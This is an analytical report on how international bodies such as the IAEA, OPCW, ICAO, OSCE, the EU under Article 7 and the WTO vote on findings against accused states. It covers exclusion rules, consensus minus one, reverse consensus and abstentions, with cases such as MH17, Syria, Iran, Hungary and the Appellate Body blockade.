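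The Soviet Union softened its position in December. Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov told the General Assembly that the veto would not apply to the daily work of the control bodies, which could follow their own rules. The Soviet Union would keep the veto for Security Council decisions, including any on punishment. Baruch refused to compromise on the veto. On 30 December the Commission endorsed the main points of his plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union never gave the consent that the plan needed to take effect.

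Dean Acheson, the American official who had overseen the study behind Baruch's plan, thought the clause on punishment was a mistake because it added nothing to the treaty and made Soviet acceptance almost impossible. A great power that broke such a treaty would be unlikely to submit just because it had lost a vote, so the other states would still have to decide whether to confront it. The nuclear and chemical treaties are closer to Molotov's distinction than to Baruch's demand. A majority of an executive organ can find a permanent member of the Security Council in breach, but that member can still veto any penalty in the Council.

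### The aviation rule and flight MH17

The Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, is stricter about excluding the parties to a dispute from the vote. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) administers it through a Council of 36 states. Under Article 84, the Council decides disagreements about the treaty that the states concerned cannot settle by negotiation. Articles 53 and 84 both bar a Council member from voting on a dispute to which it is a party. Article 53 also lets any state take part without a vote when the Council discusses a question that especially affects its interests, so the accused state can argue its case whether or not it has a seat on the Council.

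ICAO announced on 12 May 2025 that its Council had that day ruled on the merits of a dispute between members for the first time. The case concerned Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile shot down over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Australia and the Netherlands brought it against Russia in March 2022. They relied on Article 3 *bis*, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

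The procedure resembled a trial, in which the parties made written submissions and argued at hearings over several sessions. Russia disputed the Council's right to hear the case, and the Australian Foreign Minister's *ICAO Council Decision on Jurisdiction in MH17 legal proceedings* records that the Council ruled against it. Russia withdrew in June 2024, still denying that the Council had jurisdiction, according to the Malaysian news agency Bernama. The Council continued without Russia and found the claims well founded in fact and in law. The Government of the Netherlands' *ICAO Council* (2025) mentions "a large majority" but does not give the vote count. The Council issued its formal decision, with reasons, on 30 June.

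Russia had already lost its Council seat, so the exclusion rule did not affect it. In the 2022 election it received 80 votes when it needed 86, and FlightGlobal considers international disapproval of the war in Ukraine the almost certain cause of the defeat. The rule did stop Australia from voting, because Australia had a seat and was one of the accusers. Malaysia also had a seat, and it could vote because it had not joined the case, even though its national airline had lost the aircraft.

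Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice on 18 September 2025. Its foreign ministry contested the decision "on all grounds", including "fatal procedural violations" (AP, 2025). The American Society of International Law (ASIL) reports that Russia wants the Court to declare the decision null and void. Russia mainly argues that the Chicago Convention does not apply during armed conflict, because Article 89 preserves states' "freedom of action" in case of war, and that the Council therefore had no power to decide the case. Russia also challenges the standard of proof, the handling of evidence and the attribution of the attack to Russia. ASIL does not list the exclusion of the parties from the vote among Russia's grounds.

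The Council had already addressed the argument about war, holding that Article 3 *bis* does not forbid force that complies with the UN Charter, or operations in armed conflict that comply with humanitarian law. Pezzano (2026), in *Can an aggressor invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention*, argues that a state that starts a war of aggression cannot use Article 89 to escape its obligations. But he concedes that this would be hard to apply here, because no authoritative body has determined that Russia was the aggressor in eastern Ukraine in 2014. The appeal was still pending when he wrote in March 2026. Under Article 86, an appeal suspends a decision of this kind, so the finding is not binding for now. Russia calls the finding a "pre-arranged decision", according to Australian Aviation's *Canberra slams Russia’s ‘deplorable’ MH17 appeal*.

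Another Russian case exposes a flaw in the aviation rule. After its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Russia brought a complaint against 37 states that had closed their airspace to it or imposed aviation sanctions. Those that sit on the Council may not vote on the complaint. But a decision still needs 19 votes, a majority of all 36 Council members, however many the rule excludes. If 18 members were parties, the other 18 could not decide anything even if they all agreed. *Moscow’s Diplomatic Moves in Montreal*, an article in the journal *Air and Space Law*, warns that the case may test the Council's ability to reach a decision, but recommends keeping the present rules. A new treaty could avoid the problem by requiring a majority only of the members entitled to vote.

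### Where the treaty is silent

The IAEA Statute does not stop an accused state from voting. Iraq was on the Board in 1991 and cast the only vote against the finding about itself.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no rule excluding the accused state from votes on findings or penalties. When the Executive Council votes on whether to stop a challenge inspection, however, Article IX excludes both the state that requested it and the state to be inspected. Because the negotiators wrote an exclusion rule for that vote, the lack of one for findings or penalties looks like a choice, although they may simply have thought that one vote would not matter.

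Syria's own vote did not change the outcome in April 2021, when the conference of all members suspended Syria's rights. Quinn and Masterson report that Syria was one of the 15 states that voted against, after its delegate had urged the others to reject "fabricated allegations". Without Syria's vote, the result would have been 87 to 14, and the share of yes votes would have risen from 85 to 86 per cent.

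### Other ways to lose a vote

States also lose votes for reasons unrelated to the case. An IAEA member loses its vote if its unpaid contributions reach the amount it owed for the previous two years, unless the General Conference makes an exception. AP's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* cites diplomats who said that one of the 35 Board members, which they did not name, could not vote on Iran in September 2026 because it was in arrears. Such a rule protects the budget, and it can exclude a state whether that state supports or opposes a finding.

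Suspension is a penalty that follows the judgment, so Syria could still vote on its own suspension in 2021. Under Article 88 of the Chicago Convention, the ICAO Assembly must suspend a state's voting power in both the Assembly and the Council if the state fails to carry out a final decision on a dispute.

Failing to win a seat can matter more than either. The OPCW's members elect its Executive Council, and Russia has repeatedly failed to win one of the seats reserved for Eastern Europe. TASS, the Russian state news agency, reports in *Russia unable to regain OPCW Executive Council seat* that Russia received 65 votes in 2023, one fewer than it needed, then 56 in 2024 and 51 in 2025, when Slovenia received 122 and Slovakia 107. Russia also failed to win a seat at ICAO in 2025, receiving 87 votes when it needed 93, according to AVweb's *Russia ICAO Rejoin Bid Blocked*.

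An exclusion rule would stop Russia from voting in the OPCW Council only on its own case. When Russia lost its election to the Council, another state took the seat for two years, so Russia also could not vote on cases against friendly states. Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine held the region's seats from May 2024 to May 2026, and all three would probably have supported a finding against Russia. An exclusion rule that states accept in advance is easier to defend as fair, because it applies to every accused state and only in its own case. An election lets a majority remove a rival for any reason, including an unrelated quarrel.

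### How much the accused state's vote is worth

The table shows what happens in a council of 35 states when a treaty strikes out the accused member's no vote.

| Rule | Effect of striking out the vote |
|---|---|
| Majority of those present and voting | The sponsors need one yes vote fewer |
| Two thirds of those present and voting | The sponsors need two yes votes fewer |
| Two thirds of all members, still counting the accused state | None, because the target stays at 24 |
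| Two thirds of all members entitled to vote | The target falls from 24 to 23 |
| Consensus | The finding can pass if no other state objects |

Under any of the majority rules, the accused state's vote would matter only in a very close case. Neither Iraq nor Syria came close to defeating the decision against it. Letting the accused state vote under these rules does little harm and gives it one less reason to complain about the procedure. But a body that wants to make findings by consensus against unwilling states has to exclude those states from the decision, as the European Union and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe do under some of their rules.

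As at the League, excluding the accused state leaves its allies free to vote. If Article 27(3) had kept Russia from voting on Ukraine in 2022, China, which abstained, could still have vetoed the resolution. A powerful state usually has at least one ally on a council, so the rule would work best against an isolated state, which a majority could easily have outvoted without the rule.

It is less clear whether the accuser should also be kept from voting. The Mosul opinion and the Chicago Convention treat both sides alike, which makes sense when one state sues another. In nuclear and chemical cases, inspectors often raise the suspicion, and no state is formally the accuser. The nearest equivalent is the states that sponsor the resolution, and excluding them could change the result. Without the votes of its 13 sponsors, the 2011 finding against Syria would have failed, with four votes for and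 six against.

Such a rule would punish states for sponsoring a resolution, so they would look for another state to propose it. But the present rule can also look unfair. In September 2026 the United States co-sponsored the resolution on Iran and voted for it while the two countries were at war. Iran had no seat on the Board and could not vote. Without the votes of its four sponsors, the United States, Britain, France and Germany, the resolution would still have passed by 19 to three. A narrower rule could exclude a state that has brought a formal complaint or is fighting the accused state, and let other sponsors vote. It would have to define those conditions tightly. Otherwise an accuser could disqualify its opponents by naming them as parties, as Russia's complaint against 37 states shows.

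## Consensus minus one: deciding over the accused state's objection

Under consensus minus one, a body that normally needs every member's agreement can act even if the accused state objects. The rule applies the principle that nobody should judge their own case. Any other member can still block a decision, so the rule works only if none of them will protect the accused.

### The Prague rule and Yugoslavia

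The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) began in the 1970s as a forum for Western, Soviet-bloc and neutral states and decided by consensus. When its foreign ministers met in Prague on 30 and 31 January 1992, Yugoslavia was breaking up in a war, and its government could veto any CSCE response. In paragraph 16 of their Prague document, the ministers agreed that they or their senior officials could act without the consent of the state concerned in cases of "clear, gross and uncorrected violations" of its CSCE commitments.

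The rule covers only political declarations and other political steps outside the accused state's territory. The CSCE could use it to condemn a government or exclude it from meetings, but not to send observers into the country. Paragraph 16 does not specify who judges whether a violation is clear and gross. In practice the other members do so by agreeing to act, and any one of them can block action by disputing the facts or calling the violation minor.

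In July 1992 the CSCE suspended Serbia and Montenegro, the two republics that still called themselves Yugoslavia, over human rights violations and aggression, mostly against Bosnia. It planned to review the suspension by 13 October, but Yugoslavia did not return until November 2000, after Slobodan Milošević had lost power. The CSCE became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) in 1995, and the OSCE's *Serbia and Montenegro suspended as a participating State* calls the 1992 suspension the only use of the rule.

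No other member blocked the suspension. Russia was Yugoslavia's most likely defender, but it wanted good relations with the West and had voted for UN sanctions against Yugoslavia in May.

Suspension also had a drawback. From September 1992 the CSCE kept monitors in Kosovo, Sandžak and Vojvodina with Yugoslavia's permission. In 1993 Yugoslavia refused to renew that permission unless it regained its seat, and the monitors left.

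### One ally restores the block

Under consensus minus one, a finding in a council of 35 states fails if any of the 34 members other than the accused objects. If each of them had a 2 per cent chance of objecting, independently of the rest, the chance that none would object would be 0.98 to the power of 34, or about 50 per cent. With 56 other members, as in today's OSCE, it would be about 32 per cent. But governments do not object at random. A powerful accused state can press or reward the members most likely to help it, so the real chance of a finding against it is probably lower.

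Had the IAEA Board decided by consensus minus one, an ally of the accused state could have blocked most of its contested findings. This assumes that each no vote would have counted as an objection and that abstaining states would have let the text pass. Of the Board's five contested findings and two later decisions to report Iran, only the 1991 finding against Iraq would have survived, because Iraq cast the only no vote. Venezuela alone would have blocked the 2005 finding against Iran. The OPCW Council's 2020 finding against Syria, which three members opposed, would also have failed.

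Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave the OSCE a reason to use the rule again. Ukraine called for Russia's suspension, and Clingendael Spectator explains that only consensus minus one could have achieved it. The violation was gross and uncorrected, but Belarus, which had let Russian troops attack from its territory, could have blocked the decision.

PISM, a Polish research institute, considered it unrealistic to use consensus minus one in such a case. It records that 45 of the 57 members supported a mission of experts to investigate abuses in the war, while Belarus and the Central Asian states were among those that did not. Forty-five votes would have satisfied a rule requiring two thirds of all members (38) or even three quarters (43). Under consensus minus one, any of the 11 non-supporters other than Russia could have blocked a suspension by objecting.

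The supporters could still send the experts, because the OSCE's Moscow Mechanism does not require consensus, as Just Security's *When Authoritarians Undermine Multilateral Institutions* points out. Russia refused to cooperate, but the experts examined the conduct of both sides and found a pattern of Russian forces violating the laws of war. The members therefore got an independent account of the facts, although the OSCE as a body could not act on it against Russia.

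Some observers opposed suspension whatever the voting rule. Crisis Group, which studies how to prevent and end wars, argued that suspension would probably lead Russia to withdraw. The OSCE was one of the few remaining forums outside the UN where Russia and the West still talked, and it might have a role in a future ceasefire.

The OSCE also has a "consensus minus two" rule, but it would not have solved this problem. It lets ministers direct two states in a dispute to seek conciliation, with or without their consent. According to the Security and Human Rights Monitor, no one has used it, because its provisions are complicated and politically contested. Even a broader version that ignored any two objections to a finding would fail if the accused state had two allies, as Russia probably did.

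### Article 7 of the EU treaty

Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union deals with member states that violate the EU's basic values, including democracy and the rule of law. It provides for three decisions, and the accused state cannot vote on any of them. The table shows how many of the other 26 governments must agree to each.

| Decision | Votes needed | What it takes to block |
|---|---|---|
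| Clear risk of a serious breach (Council of ministers) | Four fifths, or 21 states | Six states voting no or abstaining |
| Serious and persistent breach (European Council of national leaders) | Unanimity, ignoring abstentions | One no vote |
| Suspension of rights, including voting rights (Council of ministers) | 72 per cent, or 19 states, with 65 per cent of the 26 states' population | Eight states, or a smaller group with more than 35 per cent of the population |

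The European Parliament must consent to both the four-fifths decision and the leaders' finding of a breach. The four-fifths decision is a warning that carries no penalty, and the leaders can find a breach without it.

In the EU, the finding is therefore harder to reach than the penalty, whereas at the IAEA the finding is easier to reach. The EU arrangement protects a government from condemnation by its rivals, but it can also prevent the 19 states able to impose a penalty from ever voting on one.

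EU institutions have started the procedure twice. The Commission, the EU's executive, did so against Poland in December 2017, and the Parliament did so against Hungary in September 2018. The Parliament's proposal needed two thirds of the votes cast. 448 members voted for it, 197 voted against it and 48 abstained, so it had 69 per cent if abstentions did not count and 65 per cent if they did. Hungary challenged the result, but in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Parliament had been right to leave abstentions out.

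Poland and Hungary each promised to protect the other from penalties. Article 7 excludes only the state under discussion from voting, so each could vote in the other's case. Some legal scholars proposed joining the two cases so that neither government could vote in either, but the Council never tried this. Hungary lost Poland's protection when a new Polish government took office in December 2023. By then Robert Fico had returned as prime minister of Slovakia, and he said he would oppose penalties against Hungary.

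Poland and Hungary could not have blocked the four-fifths vote without other states, so their mutual protection does not explain why the Council never held it. The Council held its eighth hearing on Hungary on 27 May 2025, according to European Movement Ireland's *Just the facts article 7 and Hungary's voting rights in the EU* (2025). Shortly before that hearing, a diplomat told Euronews (2025) that there might not be enough votes. Governments may also have seen little point in a warning when one of them had promised to veto the next step.

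Both cases moved toward closure only after voters had replaced the governments concerned. The case against Poland ended in 2024. Neither case ever reached sanctions (Genovese 2026, *MEPs on track to end article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary*). In Hungary, Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Prime Minister Viktor Orbán in April 2026. The new government reported on its reforms to the Council on 16 June, but the Council did not close the case (Wahl 2026, *Hungary*).

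The case was still open in early December 2026. Ending it requires a two-thirds majority in the Parliament. The EPP Group, the largest group there and the one Tisza belongs to, argues in *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary* that the country no longer breaches EU values. Seven Hungarian civil society organisations disagree. In *Assessment regarding the Article 7 procedure and EU fundamental values*, which the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union published in November, they welcome the government's reforms but call them "far from comprehensive". The Parliament's Socialists are demanding more reforms, and Euronews' *Socialists put brakes on Hungary's bid to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny* (2026) reports that the question has become entangled in talks about the Parliament's mid-term reshuffle.

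Meanwhile, the EU put pressure on Hungary in ways that a single ally could not block. It withheld funds, and about €10.4 billion was still frozen in May 2026. That April, nine days after the election, the Court of Justice ruled in a case the Commission had brought that a 2021 Hungarian law restricting what minors could see about homosexuality and transgender identity broke EU law. Wahl reports that the Court also found, for the first time, a breach of the EU's fundamental values. The ruling concerned one law, and the governments had still made no finding about Hungary's wider conduct after almost eight years.

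### When the chair overrules one objection

A chair can produce a similar result without a written exception by declaring consensus while one state still objects. This happened to Russia in 1995 under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Russia had warned that it would miss the 1996 deadline for phasing out CFCs, the main group of these chemicals. The treaty's compliance committee drafted a decision that supported international aid for Russia but restricted its exports of the chemicals. Russia objected when the parties met in Vienna in December. The chair declared the decision adopted anyway, and the meeting's report recorded the objection.

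The override held for several reasons. Nobody could seriously dispute the facts, because Russia had supplied them. The parties' rules also allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed, so Russia could probably have delayed the decision but not defeated it. Russia also needed foreign money to close its factories, so it had a reason to keep working with the committee. Russia stopped producing CFCs at the end of 2000.

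The UN climate talks have no such vote because their members have never agreed on a voting rule. At the Copenhagen conference of 2009, a few states, including Bolivia, Venezuela and Cuba, objected to the main agreement, and the conference only "took note" of it. A year later in Cancun, only Bolivia objected to a new package of decisions, which it considered too weak to limit warming. The conference president, Patricia Espinosa of Mexico, replied that consensus did not give one country a veto, noted Bolivia's objection and declared the package adopted.

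Espinosa's ruling held because the other governments wanted the package and acted on it. They applauded the ruling, and at later conferences they built on the package's decisions, including one to create a fund for developing countries. Bolivia said it would go to the International Court of Justice but never brought a case. The package did not accuse Bolivia of anything or require much of it, so the others did not need its cooperation. Cancun is therefore weaker evidence than Vienna about how an accused state would respond.

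Overriding a stronger state that has allies is riskier. At the 2012 Doha climate conference, the conference's Qatari president declared a package of decisions adopted while Russia, backed by Belarus and Ukraine, was trying to object. They stood, but the following June the three countries blocked the agenda of one of the climate treaty's working bodies for a whole two-week session.

A chair can also publish a text without claiming consensus. In December 2025, Hungary vetoed the EU's annual conclusions on enlargement. Denmark, which chaired the Council, then issued them as its own "Presidency conclusions" with the support of the other 26 states (European Western Balkans, *Hungary vetoes Council conclusions, Denmark issues Presidency conclusions*, 2025). A treaty body's chair could do the same with a finding of noncompliance. Everyone would know how many governments believed the accusation,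 but the accused state could fairly say that the body itself had made no finding.

### Where the rule can work

Consensus minus one is most likely to work against an isolated state whose allies have little at stake. In 1992 Russia valued its new relations with the West more than its ties to Yugoslavia. Venezuela and Cuba had objected alongside Bolivia in Copenhagen but did not block the package in Cancun. Poland had much more at stake in Hungary's case, because it expected to need Hungary's vote in its own case.

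A clear factual record also helps, because it deprives a friendly state of a respectable reason to object. Russia's own warning in 1995 did this, but the IAEA's evidence against Syria in 2011 was much easier to dispute. Clear evidence is not enough by itself, though, as Belarus's support for Russia over Ukraine shows.

A majority could outvote such a state anyway, but consensus minus one gives the finding more authority because the accused state cannot point to any other government that formally objected. The rule is unlikely to produce a finding against a state with dependable allies, which the United States and China would probably have in an AI treaty body. A treaty could preserve this authority and avoid deadlock by having members first seek consensus without the accused state, then vote after a fixed delay if another member objects, much as the OPCW's conference does when ordinary consensus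 fails.

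## Reverse consensus: a finding stands unless all agree to reject it

Consensus minus one lets any friend of the accused state block a finding. Under reverse consensus, which the WTO has used for trade disputes since 1995, neither the accused state nor its friends can block one.

### How losing states blocked trade rulings

The WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), used ordinary consensus. After the first few years, complaints usually went to a panel of three or five experts, but a panel's report was not binding until the members adopted it. The losing state could block adoption by objecting.

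The United States blocked a panel ruling against it over Section 337, an American law that companies used to keep out imports they accused of infringing their patents. The European Community had brought the complaint. *U.S. Again Blocks Panel Report on Section 337 Proceedings* (Raghavan, 1989) reports that in May 1989 the United States blocked the ruling for the fourth time in a row, with legal objections that the panel had already rejected. A losing complainant could also block a report. Canada did so after losing the case it had brought over Japanese timber tariffs, according to the news bulletin SUNS (1989).

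The WTO's *GATT disputes*, a survey of 316 complaints between 1948 and 1995, counts 136 reports. Members adopted 96 of them. The accused state blocked 28, about one in five, and members never considered most of the other 12 for adoption. Adoption became rarer toward the end, and between 1990 and 1995 members adopted only 11 of 27 reports.

Most losing states still changed their policies in the end. Hudec, Kennedy and Sgarbossa (1993), in *A Statistical Profile of GATT Dispute Settlement Cases*, followed up the complaints filed before 1990. Panels or members found a violation in 68 of them, and the outcome is known for 67. The complainant got at least a partial remedy in 60 of those 67 cases (90 per cent). The rate fell from 100 per cent before 1980 to 83 per cent in the 1980s.

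These figures slightly overstate GATT's success. The United States blocked a ruling on its tax breaks for exporters for four years, then replaced the law but left much of the problem in place, and the study counts this as a partial success. Hudec and colleagues also found nine well-founded complaints, seven of them from the 1980s, that governments had dropped because they expected GATT to be no help. The study ends before the years when adoption fell to 41 per cent.

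Adoption did not guarantee compliance either. The WTO's records show that members eventually adopted the Section 337 report, but Hudec and colleagues list the case among the failures.

A government could have good reasons to accept a ruling against it. It could blame an unpopular reform on GATT law, which was easier than agreeing to the reform in a settlement. Norway let members adopt a ruling against its import restrictions in June 1989, although more than 200,000 Norwegians had signed a petition against it. The largest traders also faced each other in repeated disputes. The United States, the European Community or one of the Community's members took part in 190 of the 207 complaints that Hudec and colleagues studied, so a state that blocked a ruling one year might need its opponent to accept one the next. A state accused of hiding weapons has much less reason to expect that kind of exchange.

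### Four automatic steps

The WTO's founders kept the panels but reversed the default at each stage of a dispute.

The first stage is the creation of a panel. Under Article 6.1 of the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding, the accused state can in effect object only once, because the members must create the panel at the next meeting unless they all agree not to. The United States used its objection on 24 November 2026, when Brazil asked for a panel on new American duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). If Brazil asks again, the United States cannot stop the panel. It also cannot stall by rejecting the panelists, because if the two sides do not agree on them within 20 days, either can have the WTO's Director-General appoint them.

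Article 16.4 then requires the members to adopt the panel's report within 60 days unless a party appeals or everyone agrees to reject it. In practice, the parties can also agree to wait. A panel reported in July 2026 on Turkish measures against Chinese electric vehicles, and the two countries have obtained delays until 17 December while they look for a settlement.

A party that appeals can challenge only the panel's legal reasoning. The appeal goes to the Appellate Body, a standing group of seven people, three of whom hear each case. These three have at most 90 days to uphold, modify or reverse the panel's conclusions. Under Article 17.14, WTO members then have 30 days to reject the result by consensus. Otherwise they must adopt it, and the parties must accept it unconditionally.

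The last stage is retaliation. If the losing state does not comply within a reasonable time, the winner can ask permission to suspend trade benefits, for example by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. Under Article 22.6, the members must grant permission unless they all agree to refuse. If the loser disputes the amount, arbitrators settle it. Under GATT, members authorised retaliation only once, in 1952.

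At every stage, rejection would need the consent of the state that asked for the panel, won the ruling or wants to retaliate, and that state will almost never give it.

### The experts' verdict

Governments still formally adopt each ruling, but three panelists or three members of the Appellate Body now decide it. Other governments can submit written objections and speak at the meeting, but this doesn't prevent the report from being adopted.

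The rule also helps states that have done nothing wrong. A report that clears the accused state takes effect as automatically as one that condemns it, so the accuser cannot keep the charge open the way Russia did at the biological weapons meeting in 2022. But governments can no longer stop a mistaken ruling, so an appeal is the only real safeguard.

WTO members kept one way to correct the experts' reading of the law. They can adopt a binding interpretation of the trade agreements, formally by a three-quarters majority. *Arrested Norm Development* points out that they have never used this power, even while the adjudicators developed highly controversial interpretations of their own. Meanwhile, the Appellate Body built up case law. In *The Crisis in Geneva*, Kucik counts more than 5,000 citations of earlier rulings in the Appellate Body's first 80 reports.

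The United States came to see this as lawmaking without its consent. It says it has identified 56 examples of the Appellate Body going beyond the agreements from 2000 to 2019. According to AFP's *WTO chief urges US to avoid paralysing trade system* (2018), American officials also complained that rulings unfairly favoured developing countries such as China.

Kucik's figures give little support to the charge of bias, since the American loss rate was 89 per cent, slightly below the average of 92 per cent for all members. The figures cannot settle the other complaint, that the tribunal exceeded its powers, because it could have done so against every member equally. In a 2008 ruling, the Appellate Body insisted that panels follow its earlier decisions. Kucik also found that American compliance fell from 65 per cent before that ruling to 46 per cent afterwards. The ruling may not have caused the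 fall, but the figures show that a state can ignore findings it cannot block.

### The block returns through appointments

Reverse consensus applies only to the four steps. Under Article 2.4, the dispute body makes its other decisions, including appointments to the Appellate Body, by ordinary consensus, and it cannot vote if consensus fails. Article 17.2 obliges members to fill vacancies as they arise. But if they disagree, no official can fill the seats for them, whereas the Director-General can fill seats on a panel.

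The United States first used this gap in 2016, when the Obama administration refused a second term to Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member of the Appellate Body. The Trump administration then blocked every appointment. In February 2018 the head of the WTO, Roberto Azevêdo, urged the administration to avoid "paralysis". Members serve four-year terms, so the Appellate Body shrank as those terms ended. In December 2019 two of the last three members finished their terms, which left too few to hear a new case.

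The breakdown of the Appellate Body let losing states block rulings again. Under Article 16.4, members cannot adopt a panel report until any appeal is over. An appeal cannot be completed while the Appellate Body has no members, so a state that loses before a panel can appeal "into the void" and keep the ruling from taking effect. Without an adopted ruling, the winner also cannot get permission to retaliate. Chang (2007), in *The Evolution and Utilization of the GATT/WTO Dispute Settlement Mechanism*, had already modelled appeals under the WTO as the counterpart of blocking under GATT. Since 2019, an appeal has been able to stop a ruling just as blocking did. Brazil can get its panel and may win its case, but the United States could still block the ruling by appealing.

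On 24 November 2026, Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, presented a proposal to start filling the Appellate Body's vacancies. It was the 102nd time the proposal had been presented, and the United States again refused. The United States also rejected the argument that the Appellate Body should work normally while members discuss reform. One idea in those talks is to make panel reports final, which would abolish the appeal and so stop members from blocking reports by appealing to a body that cannot hear them. Members discussed the idea in October, but a WTO General Council meeting that month ended without concrete decisions on reform, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

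Some WTO members have built a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, which dates from 2020. Participants send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators drawn at random from a pool of ten. Cambodia's entry in September 2026 brought the arrangement to 62 members with 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists China, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom among the participants, but not the United States or India.

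The arrangement restores binding appeals only among states that join it. In any dispute with the United States, either side can still block a panel's report by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

### Challenge inspections and the test ban

The arms control rule closest to reverse consensus is in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under that treaty, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. The Council has 12 hours to do so, and it may stop the inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

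The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has the opposite default. An inspection starts only if at least 30 of the 51 members of its planned Executive Council vote for it. China wanted a two-thirds majority (34 votes), but the negotiators settled on 30. Diplomats call the chemical rule a "red light" procedure and the nuclear one a "green light" procedure.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty |
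|---|---|---|
| If the Council does nothing | The inspection goes ahead | No inspection |
| Votes needed | 31 of 41 to stop it | 30 of 51 to start it |
| Time to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| States needed to prevent an inspection | 31, all voting to stop it | 22, by voting no, abstaining or staying away |

The chemical rule is weaker than full reverse consensus, because a large enough majority can stop an inspection even if the accuser objects. But the inspection goes ahead if as few as 11 of the Council's 41 members don't vote to stop it. If the accuser and the accused both sit on the Council, neither may vote, and nine of the other 39 members are enough.

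Under the test-ban treaty, an inspection needs the Council's approval to begin but not to continue. The inspectors must send the Council a progress report within 25 days of approval, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of all Council members, 26 states, votes to end it. The accuser's supporters therefore have to win only the vote to approve the inspection.

Neither rule has been tested in practice. There is no record of a state requesting a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and the test-ban treaty is not in force. Governments have not used challenge inspections to harass each other, a risk the Convention addresses by letting the Council consider making an accuser pay for an abusive request. But they have not used them against real suspects either. The voting rule can hardly be the reason, since an accuser would rarely lose the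 vote. More likely, governments worry about revealing their intelligence, provoking a similar demand in return, or sending inspectors to a site where they find nothing.

### Who chooses the experts

Under full reverse consensus, even a great power with many allies cannot block a finding once the experts have made it. In a trade dispute, the winning complainant keeps the finding in place by refusing to reject it. Where inspectors raise the suspicion and no state is formally the accuser, any one member that wanted the finding to stand could do the same.

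That makes the choice of experts far more important. The United States could not block rulings it disliked, so it blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which wrote them. To prevent this, a new treaty body could let member states appoint experts by vote, as the IAEA Board does when it chooses its Director General by a two-thirds majority. An official could make the appointments if governments failed to agree, as happens with WTO panels. Experts could also stay in office until their successors arrived, which would have stopped the United States from emptying the Appellate Body by waiting for its members' terms to end.

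Such rules would keep the experts working, but a powerful state might still refuse to accept their rulings. The American blockade grew out of years of complaints about the Appellate Body's decisions. If the other members had been able to outvote the United States on appointments, the Appellate Body might have survived, but the United States could have ignored its rulings or left the WTO.

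## Abstentions, voting blocs and the charge of political verdicts

Governments hardly have to take a position on a finding under reverse consensus, but they do when a council votes, and many abstain. Only three members of the IAEA Board opposed the June 2025 finding against Iran, but 13 others abstained or did not vote. Accused states cite such abstentions as evidence that a verdict was political, while sponsors tend to discount them. An abstaining government may doubt the evidence, but it may also be loyal to a group, depend on one side or want to stay out of a quarrel between great powers.

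### Why governments abstain

When the Board voted on Syria in 2011, many governments objected to the evidence. Director General Yukiya Amano had concluded that the bombed building was "very likely" a reactor. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 mostly developing countries, considered that conclusion too weak to support a finding. Hibbs (2011), in *The IAEA and Syria*, writes that the agency had told them a month earlier that its experts were virtually certain, and that cautious lawyers had added the qualification.

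The source of the evidence added to the doubts. Amano had started with American intelligence and then found public data to support it. Inspectors had not checked the findings in Syria since June 2008, and Amano had not followed American advice to demand a special inspection. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Tough Choices Facing the IAEA and the Non-Aligned Movement* (2011) also stressed that the finding rested on intelligence rather than inspections.

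NAM ambassadors regarded most of the abstentions as a vote of no confidence in Amano and the agency's inspections. Hibbs considers this distrust the most fundamental obstacle to future findings. He also thinks many governments let unrelated politics decide their vote, which was easier because the Board had no common understanding of noncompliance.

Bloc loyalty also played a part. NAM members set up a Vienna chapter in 2003 to coordinate their positions on safeguards. According to Hibbs, its talking points had since won over many Board members, including many of those that abstained on Syria. But NAM members did not always vote together. IDSA's *The Iranian Nuclear Imbroglio and the NAM Summit*, from an Indian defence think tank, compares the movement's joint statements, which praised Iran's cooperation, with its members' votes. All eight states that did not support reporting Iran in February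 2006 belonged to NAM, but so did several supporters, including India and Egypt. In November 2011, five months after the divided vote on Syria, 32 states backed a resolution on Iran and only Cuba and Ecuador opposed it, though that text was easier to support because it made no new finding.

India's votes on Iran show how a state can have mixed motives. India voted for the 2005 finding against Iran. Outlook India reported that this shocked Iranian diplomats, who had expected its support. India also voted to report Iran in 2006. Varadarajan (2006) quotes its foreign ministry calling that resolution "well-balanced" and noting that the sponsors had accepted several NAM amendments. Critics blamed Western pressure, while IDSA argues that India had its own reasons not to want a nuclear-armed Iran. The Tribune pointed out that India abstained on another resolution in June 2022, shortly before Iran's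 foreign minister visited. India abstained again on the 2025 finding.

South Africa has shared the inspectors' concerns about Iran but hesitated over resolutions. In June 2022 it voted for a resolution that its foreign ministry called "a gentle push", not a punishment, in *NPT Safeguards in Islamic Republic of Iran* (DIRCO, 2022). That November its ambassador praised the agency's impartiality and was "gravely concerned" that Iran had made no progress in answering the agency's questions, but had reservations about the next resolution (Molekane, *Explanation of Vote*, 2022). South Africa abstained on the finding in 2025.

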